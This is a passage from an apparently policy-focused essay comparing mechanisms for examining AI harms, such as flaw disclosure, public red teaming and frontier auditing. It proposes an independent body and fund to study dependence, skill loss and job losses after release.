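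| Flaw disclosure and safe harbour | Reporting after release | Helps | Helps where outsiders can test | Nobody, though anyone may |
| Public red teaming | Who does the testing | Little effect | Helps for quick harms | Nobody |

*Frontier AI Auditing* comes closest to making someone responsible for examining these risks, because its lead auditor would have to cover addiction and emotional dependence, though not the loss of skills or jobs.

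Combining these changes could go further. An outside body, perhaps a regulator advised by people who don't work in AI, would write the list of harms, and the fund would reserve part of its budget for harms that no developer has reason to pay for. One per cent of a $10 million contribution is $100,000, which would have covered participants' payments in two experiments like the one by Zhao and colleagues, but not staff or recruitment costs. Developers would have to share usage data under strict privacy rules, and the work would continue after release, with no launch date to meet.

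This would suit dependence and loss of skill, which researchers could study through a staggered rollout of a new feature. Job losses are better left to labour economists at a statistics office, who would need data from all the developers, which no single client's contract can provide.
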